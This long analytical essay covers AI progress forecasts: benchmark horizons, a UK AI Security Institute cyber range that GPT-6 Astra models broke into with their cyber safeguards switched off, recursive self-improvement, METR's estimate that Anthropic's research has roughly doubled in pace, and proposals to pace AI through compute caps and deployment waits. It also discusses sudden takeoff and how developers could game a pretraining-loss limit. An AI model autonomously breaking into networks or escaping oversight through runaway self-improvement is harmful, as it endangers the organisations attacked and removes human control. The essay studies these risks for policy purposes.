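In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the standard charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the charts.

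Naam takes this gap as evidence that real progress is slower and less alarming. That may be right, but the data also fit a more worrying reading. If poor judgment keeps models from using their other skills on real projects, as short range limited early aircraft, then the gap shows how much ability models have but can't yet use. An improvement in judgment could then close much of the gap quickly.

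### The cyber range as a test case

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a result that looks like a jump in capability. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in.

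| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure.

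The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the models passed a somewhat easier test than the institute had intended. These conditions make the result less alarming for real companies, but they don't explain why one OpenAI model always failed and the next always succeeded.

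Breaking into a network is a long task with no partial credit, so steady progress could have taken OpenAI's models over a threshold, but the size of the improvement required makes this less plausible. If every step has to succeed, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% requires the error rate per step to fall about 22-fold, however many steps there are. With so few runs, the true change could be smaller. Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a success rate of about 76%, and Sol's result might have been bad luck. But even going from 20% to 76% requires errors to fall roughly sixfold within months.

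An ability to recover from mistakes would produce a jump more easily. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can do this has something like the extra attempts in the earlier 50-step example. If so, a fairly modest change in one skill may have led to an abrupt change in what the models could accomplish.

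To tell whether the underlying skill jumped, we would need a finer measure than the number of successful runs, such as how much of the network each of several older models controlled before it failed. Once the models could solve the range, progress in the time and money they needed was fast but gradual, with GPT-6.2 Astra using a little over a third as much of each as its predecessor.

### What each argument needs

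The smoothing argument can still hold if capability has thresholds, as long as people can see them coming. Early scaling still uses up spare compute, and the last stretch can still be slower. But Zero Energy undermines the argument from surprise, because the institute had tested OpenAI's earlier models and was still surprised. If one model fails every time and the next succeeds every time, testing the first gives little warning. To get more warning, governments would need to track the component skills and test models often enough to get several results between "never" and "always".

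An upward bend in the capability trend is a bigger problem for the smoothing argument than a threshold. The 2024 bend came with reasoning training, and larger pretraining runs before then would not have used up that gain. When the trend's slope doubles, the time between any two levels of capability halves, which can easily cancel the months that early scaling was supposed to add shortly before transformative AI arrives.

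A large jump above the trend would defeat the smoothing argument, because there would be no intermediate models to study. Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff depends on a jump big enough to skip the levels of capability at which people could still correct their mistakes. The record so far gives limited support for such a jump. The clearest jump on Epoch AI's index was equal to about a year of progress, and no system has yet gone from ordinary to vastly superhuman in every area at once. But Yudkowsky feared a jump late in AI development, so years of smooth progress beforehand are not strong evidence against it.

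The argument that scaling shortens timelines doesn't depend on jumps. If danger begins at some level of capability, reaching that level a year sooner leaves a year less to prepare, even if progress is smooth. Jumps can weaken the argument if they depend on ideas that nobody can hurry. In that case, scaling doesn't bring the danger closer, and the leading developer's pace matters less than either side assumes. The argument is strongest if larger models and more experiments help researchers find such ideas, because faster scaling then also brings the next jump sooner.

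## What happens when AI does the AI research?

If AI does AI research, one speedup in AI progress could lead to another. A better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model, and so on. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic doesn't think AI has reached that point, or that it inevitably will. But scaling early may start this feedback loop sooner, and the chips that developers bought for training may make it run faster.

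### When the loop speeds itself up

Suppose AI has taken over all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If the AI researchers double software efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above one, and more time if *r* is below one.

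If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so even with twice as many researchers, it takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time needed if *r* = 2 | Time needed if *r* = 0.5 |
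|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All four | 2.6 years | 15 years |

The condition follows from the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, d*Q*/d*t* = *k* · *E*^λ · *Q*^(1 − β). Here *E* stands for all research effort, not only experimental compute. Once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, *E* grows in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, *Q*. The growth rate of *Q* is then proportional to *Q*^(λ − β), which rises with *Q* only if λ is greater than β. In this notation, *r* is λ/β, and the table uses λ = 1.

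### Why the stock of chips matters

The number of chips affects how fast the loop runs, but doesn't change *r*. In a 2023 example from Davidson, which Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, a developer trains an AGI with 10³² operations over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computing power for software research. If each copy of the AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the developer can run 100 million copies.

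Davidson supposed that 20,000 good human researchers were doubling software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. The easy ideas will have been found by the time AGI arrives, so he assumed the next doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. He estimated that 100 million AGIs would still complete that doubling in about a month.

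A larger stock of chips would make the burst even faster. In Parrack's figures, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that ten times the chips would make it a little over three times as fast. That is why Lovely thought Altman's plan to make more chips contradicted Altman's worry about overhang.

### Experiments need chips too

A hundred million researchers can't do much if they have to wait for experiments. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptics' view, in which the first few thousand AI researchers do all the work that doesn't need a long training run or a new chip factory, then sit idle until the run finishes or the factory is built.

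The usual way to model this treats research as the product of two inputs, labour and compute, each raised to a power. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a developer with a fixed number of chips has to make its researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research.

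Davidson assumed a tighter bottleneck. His model has a parameter, ρ, for how easily one input can replace another, and he set it at −0.5 based on similar cases in economics. A simplified version with two equally important inputs is

research speed = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the looser formula with both powers at one half. The table shows how much faster research gets when labour grows but compute doesn't.

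| Increase in research labour | Research speed, looser bottleneck (ρ near 0) | Research speed, tighter bottleneck (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 4 times |

With the tighter bottleneck, adding AI researchers can make research at most four times as fast until more chips arrive. Any software explosion then fizzles out, whatever *r* is. But the two columns hardly differ at first, so a company whose researchers are four times as productive can't tell from its own progress which column applies to it.

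Even the looser bottleneck makes acceleration harder. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the AI workforce makes research only 1.46 times as fast. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, so it arrives only slightly faster than the last one. For the loop to accelerate on a fixed number of chips, *r* must exceed about 1.8 (1/0.55) instead of 1.

The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold would fall back to 1. This probably happens to some extent. But Magic found that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones, so researchers still need to run some experiments near full size.

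This matters because *r* may well lie between the two thresholds. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year. Suppose that before AI helped much, research labour doubled every year. Research input would then have grown about 2.4-fold a year on Greenblatt's formula, or 1.26 doublings. If software efficiency doubled once a year, as Davidson thought in 2023, *r* was about 0.8. If it quadrupled each year, *r* was about 1.6, which is enough for an explosion only if experiments come to need less compute.

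Progress could become much faster even below the threshold. With *r* at 0.8, full automation and compute still tripling every year, software efficiency would settle at more than two doublings a year instead of one. That pace would be steady, and it would depend on how quickly chipmakers could supply more chips.

### Davidson's model and what has overtaken it

Davidson's 2023 model puts these pieces together. It ranks every AI by the effective compute needed to train it, and its main inputs are:

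- **The training requirement.** The median estimate for AI that can do every job is 10³⁵ operations.
- **The gap.** AI that can do all jobs needs between one and nine factors of ten more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson thought about four most likely.
- **Investment.** Spending grows at its existing rate until a "wakeup" around 2034, when everyone realises how important AI is. After that it grows as fast as wartime spending on munitions, or as fast as the chip industry has grown in its best periods.
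- **Bottlenecks.** These include ρ and a penalty for having many researchers work on the same problem at once.

At each step, the model calculates how much of the research AI can do, how much faster software and hardware improve as a result, and how much effective compute the next AI gets. Better AI then does more of the research. Davidson ran the model many times with different values for its sixteen main parameters. In the typical run, AI took over much of AI and chip research around 2040, and the next two years brought more progress than decades had before. AI could do all jobs by 2043, about three years after it could do 20% of them. Davidson thought superintelligence would follow within one to twelve months.

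A lower training requirement brings the explosion forward and a higher one delays it, but according to Astral Codex Ten it is hard to find settings that remove it altogether. The requirement's effect on the steepness of the takeoff seems less clear. Suppose the AGI in Davidson's example needed a hundred times less compute to train. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, the AGI would be about a tenth of the size, and each copy would need a tenth as much compute to run. The smaller training cluster could then run 10 million copies instead of 100 million, and the first doubling of software would take ten times as long.

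But a low requirement would also bring AGI earlier, when people had used up fewer easy ideas. If the next doubling were only ten times harder than it was in 2023, instead of a hundred times, that would cancel out the effect of having fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Developers would probably also have more room to increase their spending, which would make the takeoff steeper. So a low requirement would clearly leave less time before AGI, and it might not make the takeoff gentler.

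Two of Davidson's guesses now look too late. He expected the wakeup in 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late in 2023, and the largest cloud companies have since quadrupled their capital spending. He also expected AI to start greatly speeding up AI research around 2040, but that seems to have begun in 2026. His three-year takeoff hasn't had a proper test, partly because people disagree about whether AI can already do 20% of jobs.

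### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay for the work.

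METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

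When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A doubling in pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. The near-doubling that Epoch AI found in April 2024 came when AI did little AI research. METR's baseline comes mostly after that earlier speedup, so the new acceleration is in addition to it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

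After Anthropic's Mythos Preview did unusually well in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might simply have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. That would have brought future capabilities forward, and Anthropic couldn't have kept up the pace afterwards. The smoothing argument predicts this pattern of a burst followed by slower progress. Instead, fast progress continued, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further over the next year.

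Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can partly check the growth in test scores, but not the reasons for attributing it to AI.

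The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and its rate didn't otherwise change. The faster trend becomes clear only after adding Anthropic's unreleased models. Even well-informed people underestimated it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

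Anthropic's public statements made AI's effect on its research sound slightly less dramatic than its private ones did. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

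The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, where AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before it contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

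### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. They would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for that growth to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of it.
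2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute hasn't grown faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it may need to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to researchers living in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside. Adding nine colleagues for every researcher would help much less, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

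Earlier estimates were lower.

| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, spring 2026, using Greenblatt's figure | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa, July 2026, from coding alone | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Cotra, November 2026 | About 10 times | 2 times |

These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Todd estimates progress from labour, while Cotra does the reverse. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person per day. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI helped with nothing else, output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa finds that this figure barely changes with how well coding can substitute for other research work, but that it falls to around 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result.

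Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold, but this is weak support because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial by METR in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had little experience with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff, but nobody has been able to repeat the trial properly with newer models. METR (2026) reported in February that its follow-up experiment had become unreliable, largely because more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

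People may also be faster without getting much more done. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

Ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast under the looser bottleneck and 2.3 times as fast under the tighter one. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for algorithms is compatible with either. If the tighter bottleneck is right, Anthropic has already had more than half of the fourfold speed-up that AI labour could ever give it on a fixed stock of chips, whereas if the looser one is right, most of the acceleration is still to come.

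### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI reports something closer to a completion rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well coding agents do on the company's own research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
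|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for customers. The share of all research that AI can do may be quite different from these figures, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would need, and researchers presumably don't pick tasks for AI at random.

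A simple calculation shows why these percentages can mislead. Suppose all tasks matter equally, the tasks AI completes take no human time, and people must do whatever AI can't.

| Share of tasks AI completes | Most that researchers could speed up |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Going from 80% to 95% adds far more than going from 23% to 46%. Steady progress in what AI can do could therefore produce a sudden acceleration near the end, unless experiments hold it back. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report published in September, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

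Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports results from a standard test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Claude has also done an open-ended project, in which Anthropic asked teams of agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring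 rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at choosing what to work on. To test this, it took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to what the researcher did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had done badly.

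By September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had introduced three measures: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. On the first measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated the same data and projected that AI would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This would require AI to take over the last and hardest tasks as quickly as it took over the first ones.

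### Does early scaling soften the burst or bring it forward?

Scaling now can both bring transformative AI sooner and make its arrival smoother, but the argument for smoothness is weaker when AI can do AI research. The chips used to train a model become free when the run ends, and if the model is good enough, they can help run AI researchers or experiments. A developer that has put all its spare compute into training has no compute overhang in the usual sense, but it may still have everything it needs for a burst of research.

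The smoothing argument is stronger if early scaling leads to automation while the world has fewer chips. Suppose a developer moves existing chips from other work into training, without buying more, and fully automates AI research six months sooner. If compute triples every year, the developer then has about 58% as many chips as it would have had six months later, and research is about three-quarters as fast on Parrack's figures. A burst of progress that would have taken three months takes four. The world therefore loses six months before automation and gains one month during the burst, which makes the transition smoother overall only if that one month is at least as useful as the six.

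If the burst would have taken a year, having fewer chips lengthens it by nearly four months, or a bit less because new chips keep arriving. So a smaller stock of chips adds the least time when the burst is fastest, which is when people would need the time most. And if the developer buys extra chips to automate research sooner, and chipmakers expand to meet the demand, it may have as many chips when that happens as it would have had later. In that case, automation comes six months earlier and the burst is no slower.

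There is a better case for using models in research as they become able to help. If nobody had used AI for research until it could do all of it, the whole speed-up would have come at once. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have watched the speed-up grow over more than a year, and METR studied it partway through. Using models this way closes a deployment overhang without a larger training run. But it also starts the loop of AI speeding up AI research sooner, which is why some people want developers to wait before using each new model for research.

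The evidence from 2026 suggests that scaling's larger effect so far has been to start AI-driven AI research sooner. AI is accelerating research more than a decade earlier than Davidson's model predicted, and METR found the pace rising after years of heavy scaling, when it should have started to ease if the smoothing argument were right. Progress might have been even more sudden if developers had held back on scaling and somebody had automated research later with many more chips. But scaling now prevents that more sudden burst only if chips are what limit it, and in that case every extra chip built because of scaling makes the burst faster.

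## Would slowing down store up a later jump?

If scaling early uses up progress that would otherwise come later in a rush, then a developer that slows down may only postpone a jump and make it bigger. This worry was mostly theoretical until late 2026, when researchers and developers proposed specific ways to slow AI and Anthropic started trying two of them.

### Two conditions for a jump

*Cruxes for overhang*, the 2023 post by AI Impacts, considers a policy that limits how much compute developers can use in a training run. It concludes that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if both of these are true:

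- The limit ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
- AI can then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

What developers could do without the limit matters only if it fails to hold. It could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country's breakthrough. Companies might also move abroad to escape a national limit. A fixed limit also gets harder to police over time, because the world has more compute each year and more people can afford a run that breaks it.

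AI Impacts compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In the first, AI returns to its old trend as soon as the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind permanently. The fraction of the delay that survives, *f* in the break-even formula, is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

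It suggests imagining that somebody had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute is almost all that matters, and a pause during which chips pile up would end in a jump. If the result would have been much worse, developers also needed several years of learning, which they can't replace just by using more machines. The second result seems likelier, because better methods and data account for most of the progress since GPT-4.

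### What would be waiting at the end of a pause

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 forum post, argues that AI would only partly catch up after a pause, because the pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress needs. The strength of this argument differs between chips, algorithms, data and engineering experience.

**Chips.** AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a long pause would lead chipmakers to build fewer factories. The post's author also saw the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause wouldn't remove every bottleneck, but that shortage happened while everyone was buying, so it doesn't show that chips would still be scarce after a pause. The argument is also weaker for short pauses, because a new factory takes four or five years to build and the chips arriving in the next year or two will come mostly from existing factories.

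If a government banned only large training runs, researchers could still use small ones to look for better algorithms, though they couldn't be sure that these algorithms would also work at full size. AI Impacts doubts that such a ban would make algorithms improve faster than before, because a company that could easily have sped up this research would already have done so.

**Data.** Developers collect data from their chatbots' customers on how people use AI and where it fails. A developer that kept its products running during a pause would still collect this data, and its staff could also build new tasks for reinforcement learning. Data could therefore accumulate at nearly the usual rate unless the pause also covered products.

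**Engineering experience.** AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Developers would miss out on that experience during a slowdown, and some engineers would leave for other work. This loss of experience used to be one of the best reasons to expect a slow recovery. It is a weaker reason now that AI does much of the research, because AI agents might find and fix the problems of an unfamiliar training run much faster than people could.

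To see how partial catch-up works, suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, but during a two-year pause chips only double each year and methods improve by only 30% a year. By the end, developers have 6.8 times their starting effective compute (2² × 1.3²), instead of 100 times. If they use it all at once, AI jumps ahead by about ten months of progress at the usual pace, but it is still about fourteen months behind where it would have been without the pause.

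The forum post's author would be much less surprised by a sharp jump if a pause held back only one input while the others continued as usual. Most of the 2026 proposals would hold back only one input.

The author also questions the usual comparison between smooth and sudden progress. For example, AI could gain one point of capability a year for ten years, or stay at zero for nine years and gain all ten points in the last. The smooth path looks better if danger begins at ten points, because researchers get years with models just below that level. But if danger begins at two points, the smooth path reaches it in two years, while the sudden path stays at zero for seven more. Nobody knows which level is dangerous, so the smooth path may not be the safer one.

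### Few other technologies have jumped after a pause

If pauses usually stored up progress, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs for cases where something external stopped progress and a burst followed. The search found no good example.

The closest example of a pause storing up a later jump was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and somebody put one in a car. The record rose rapidly for two years, almost caught up with its earlier trend, and then stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, somebody might have used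 a jet engine earlier.

The capacity of optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but the stall came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Prohibition is a better test of what happens when a government reverses a ban. Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than before it began. That doesn't suggest alcohol suddenly became much cheaper, although AI Impacts couldn't find good data on costs.

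AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. A ban also destroys excitement about a technology. Investors can return quickly afterwards, but skilled people take longer to attract back. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump.

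This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because AI Impacts doesn't count how many of the technologies had an external interruption. A reader on the AI Impacts blog also objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

The land speed record supports that objection. Jet engines kept improving because racing cars made up almost none of the market for them. If a government stopped all work on AI, chipmakers would lose some of their best customers, and chips would improve more slowly. But if it stopped only the research and let companies keep selling AI, demand for chips would stay high. So the policy that does less economic damage is also more likely to leave a large stock of compute behind.

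### What each proposal stores up

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability rises, without stopping development. The main proposals of late 2026 do this in different ways, and each leaves something different unused.

| Proposal | What accumulates | What a sudden end would release |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on pretraining loss | Better training methods | A much stronger base model in one training run |
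| A cap on compute for capabilities research | Chips doing other work | Several times more compute for research |
| A wait before using new models for research | Trained models | Research assistants as advanced as the wait was long |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the limit on loss when he published the company's figures. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months.

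They warn that companies would still have a reason to look for better methods, so they would accumulate discoveries they weren't yet allowed to use. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. Spies or departing staff could also take the discoveries to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues favour the obvious remedy, which is to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

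Companies could also game the limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep improving their models after pretraining, which would reduce the overhang but make the limit less effective, because existing base models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

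The AI Futures Project prefers to move compute away from research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. A later version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap compute for capabilities research at 15% and have independent auditors check how companies use their chips. The cap covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Companies would keep using their chips, mostly to serve paying customers, but could move those chips back to research very quickly.

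A waiting period lets developers train a new model but not use it straight away to help build the next one. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, decided against making developers also stop training during the wait, because a training pause would build up an algorithmic overhang and encourage developers to submit fewer versions of a model for testing.

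The wait has an advantage over the other two proposals because it limits how much unused progress can build up. Under a 60-day rule, the unused models are never more than 60 days ahead of the ones in use, however long the rule stays in force, whereas unused methods can keep accumulating for as long as a limit on loss lasts. This is less reassuring if AI is improving explosively, because 60 days could then be a very large step.

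A developer could also avoid storing up a later jump by taking compute for safety research from its customers. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this doesn't change when any new capability arrives, because capabilities research keeps all its chips. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe in the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts this to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research. The result depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured, but it shows that slowing down isn't the only way to get more safety work done before AI becomes dangerous.

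### How much time the proposals would buy

Researchers have used models built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the delays. "Full automation" here means that AI can do all the work of the best human AI researchers as well as they can.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
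| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate, and a simple calculation suggests it is at least plausible. In their example of what a company might disclose, 64% of its compute goes to capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that by more than three-quarters. But the cap limits only research's share of the company's compute, so research compute can still grow as the total grows. If the total triples every year, research compute will return to its earlier level after about sixteen months. The cap would therefore delay the growth of research compute by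 a little over a year rather than stop it.

Lifland's figures for the waiting period are medians from very wide ranges. They are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so developers could keep using minor upgrades immediately and the real delay might be shorter. The estimates for the 14-day wait also depend on developers keeping to it throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

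Gould and Bostock explain that the wait causes so little delay because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. They quote Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod" that keeps the automation loop from running out of control. The comparison fits because the rule slows research most when research is fastest. A two-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one while progress is slow, but far behind when progress is explosive. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the wait with a compute cap, which slows progress immediately.

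Anthropic's six-week delay is an almost perfect example of catch-up, because the company held back one input while everything else kept moving. It moved one pretraining run from November to January, but the run can begin with whatever the company learned in between. Even the critic of overhang arguments would be less surprised by a jump here, though that depends on which input is held back. The delay may have a larger effect than it does in the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that the company is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which should slow the other research too.

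### When a reserve does more harm than good

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They argue that the overhang makes a slowdown harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand.

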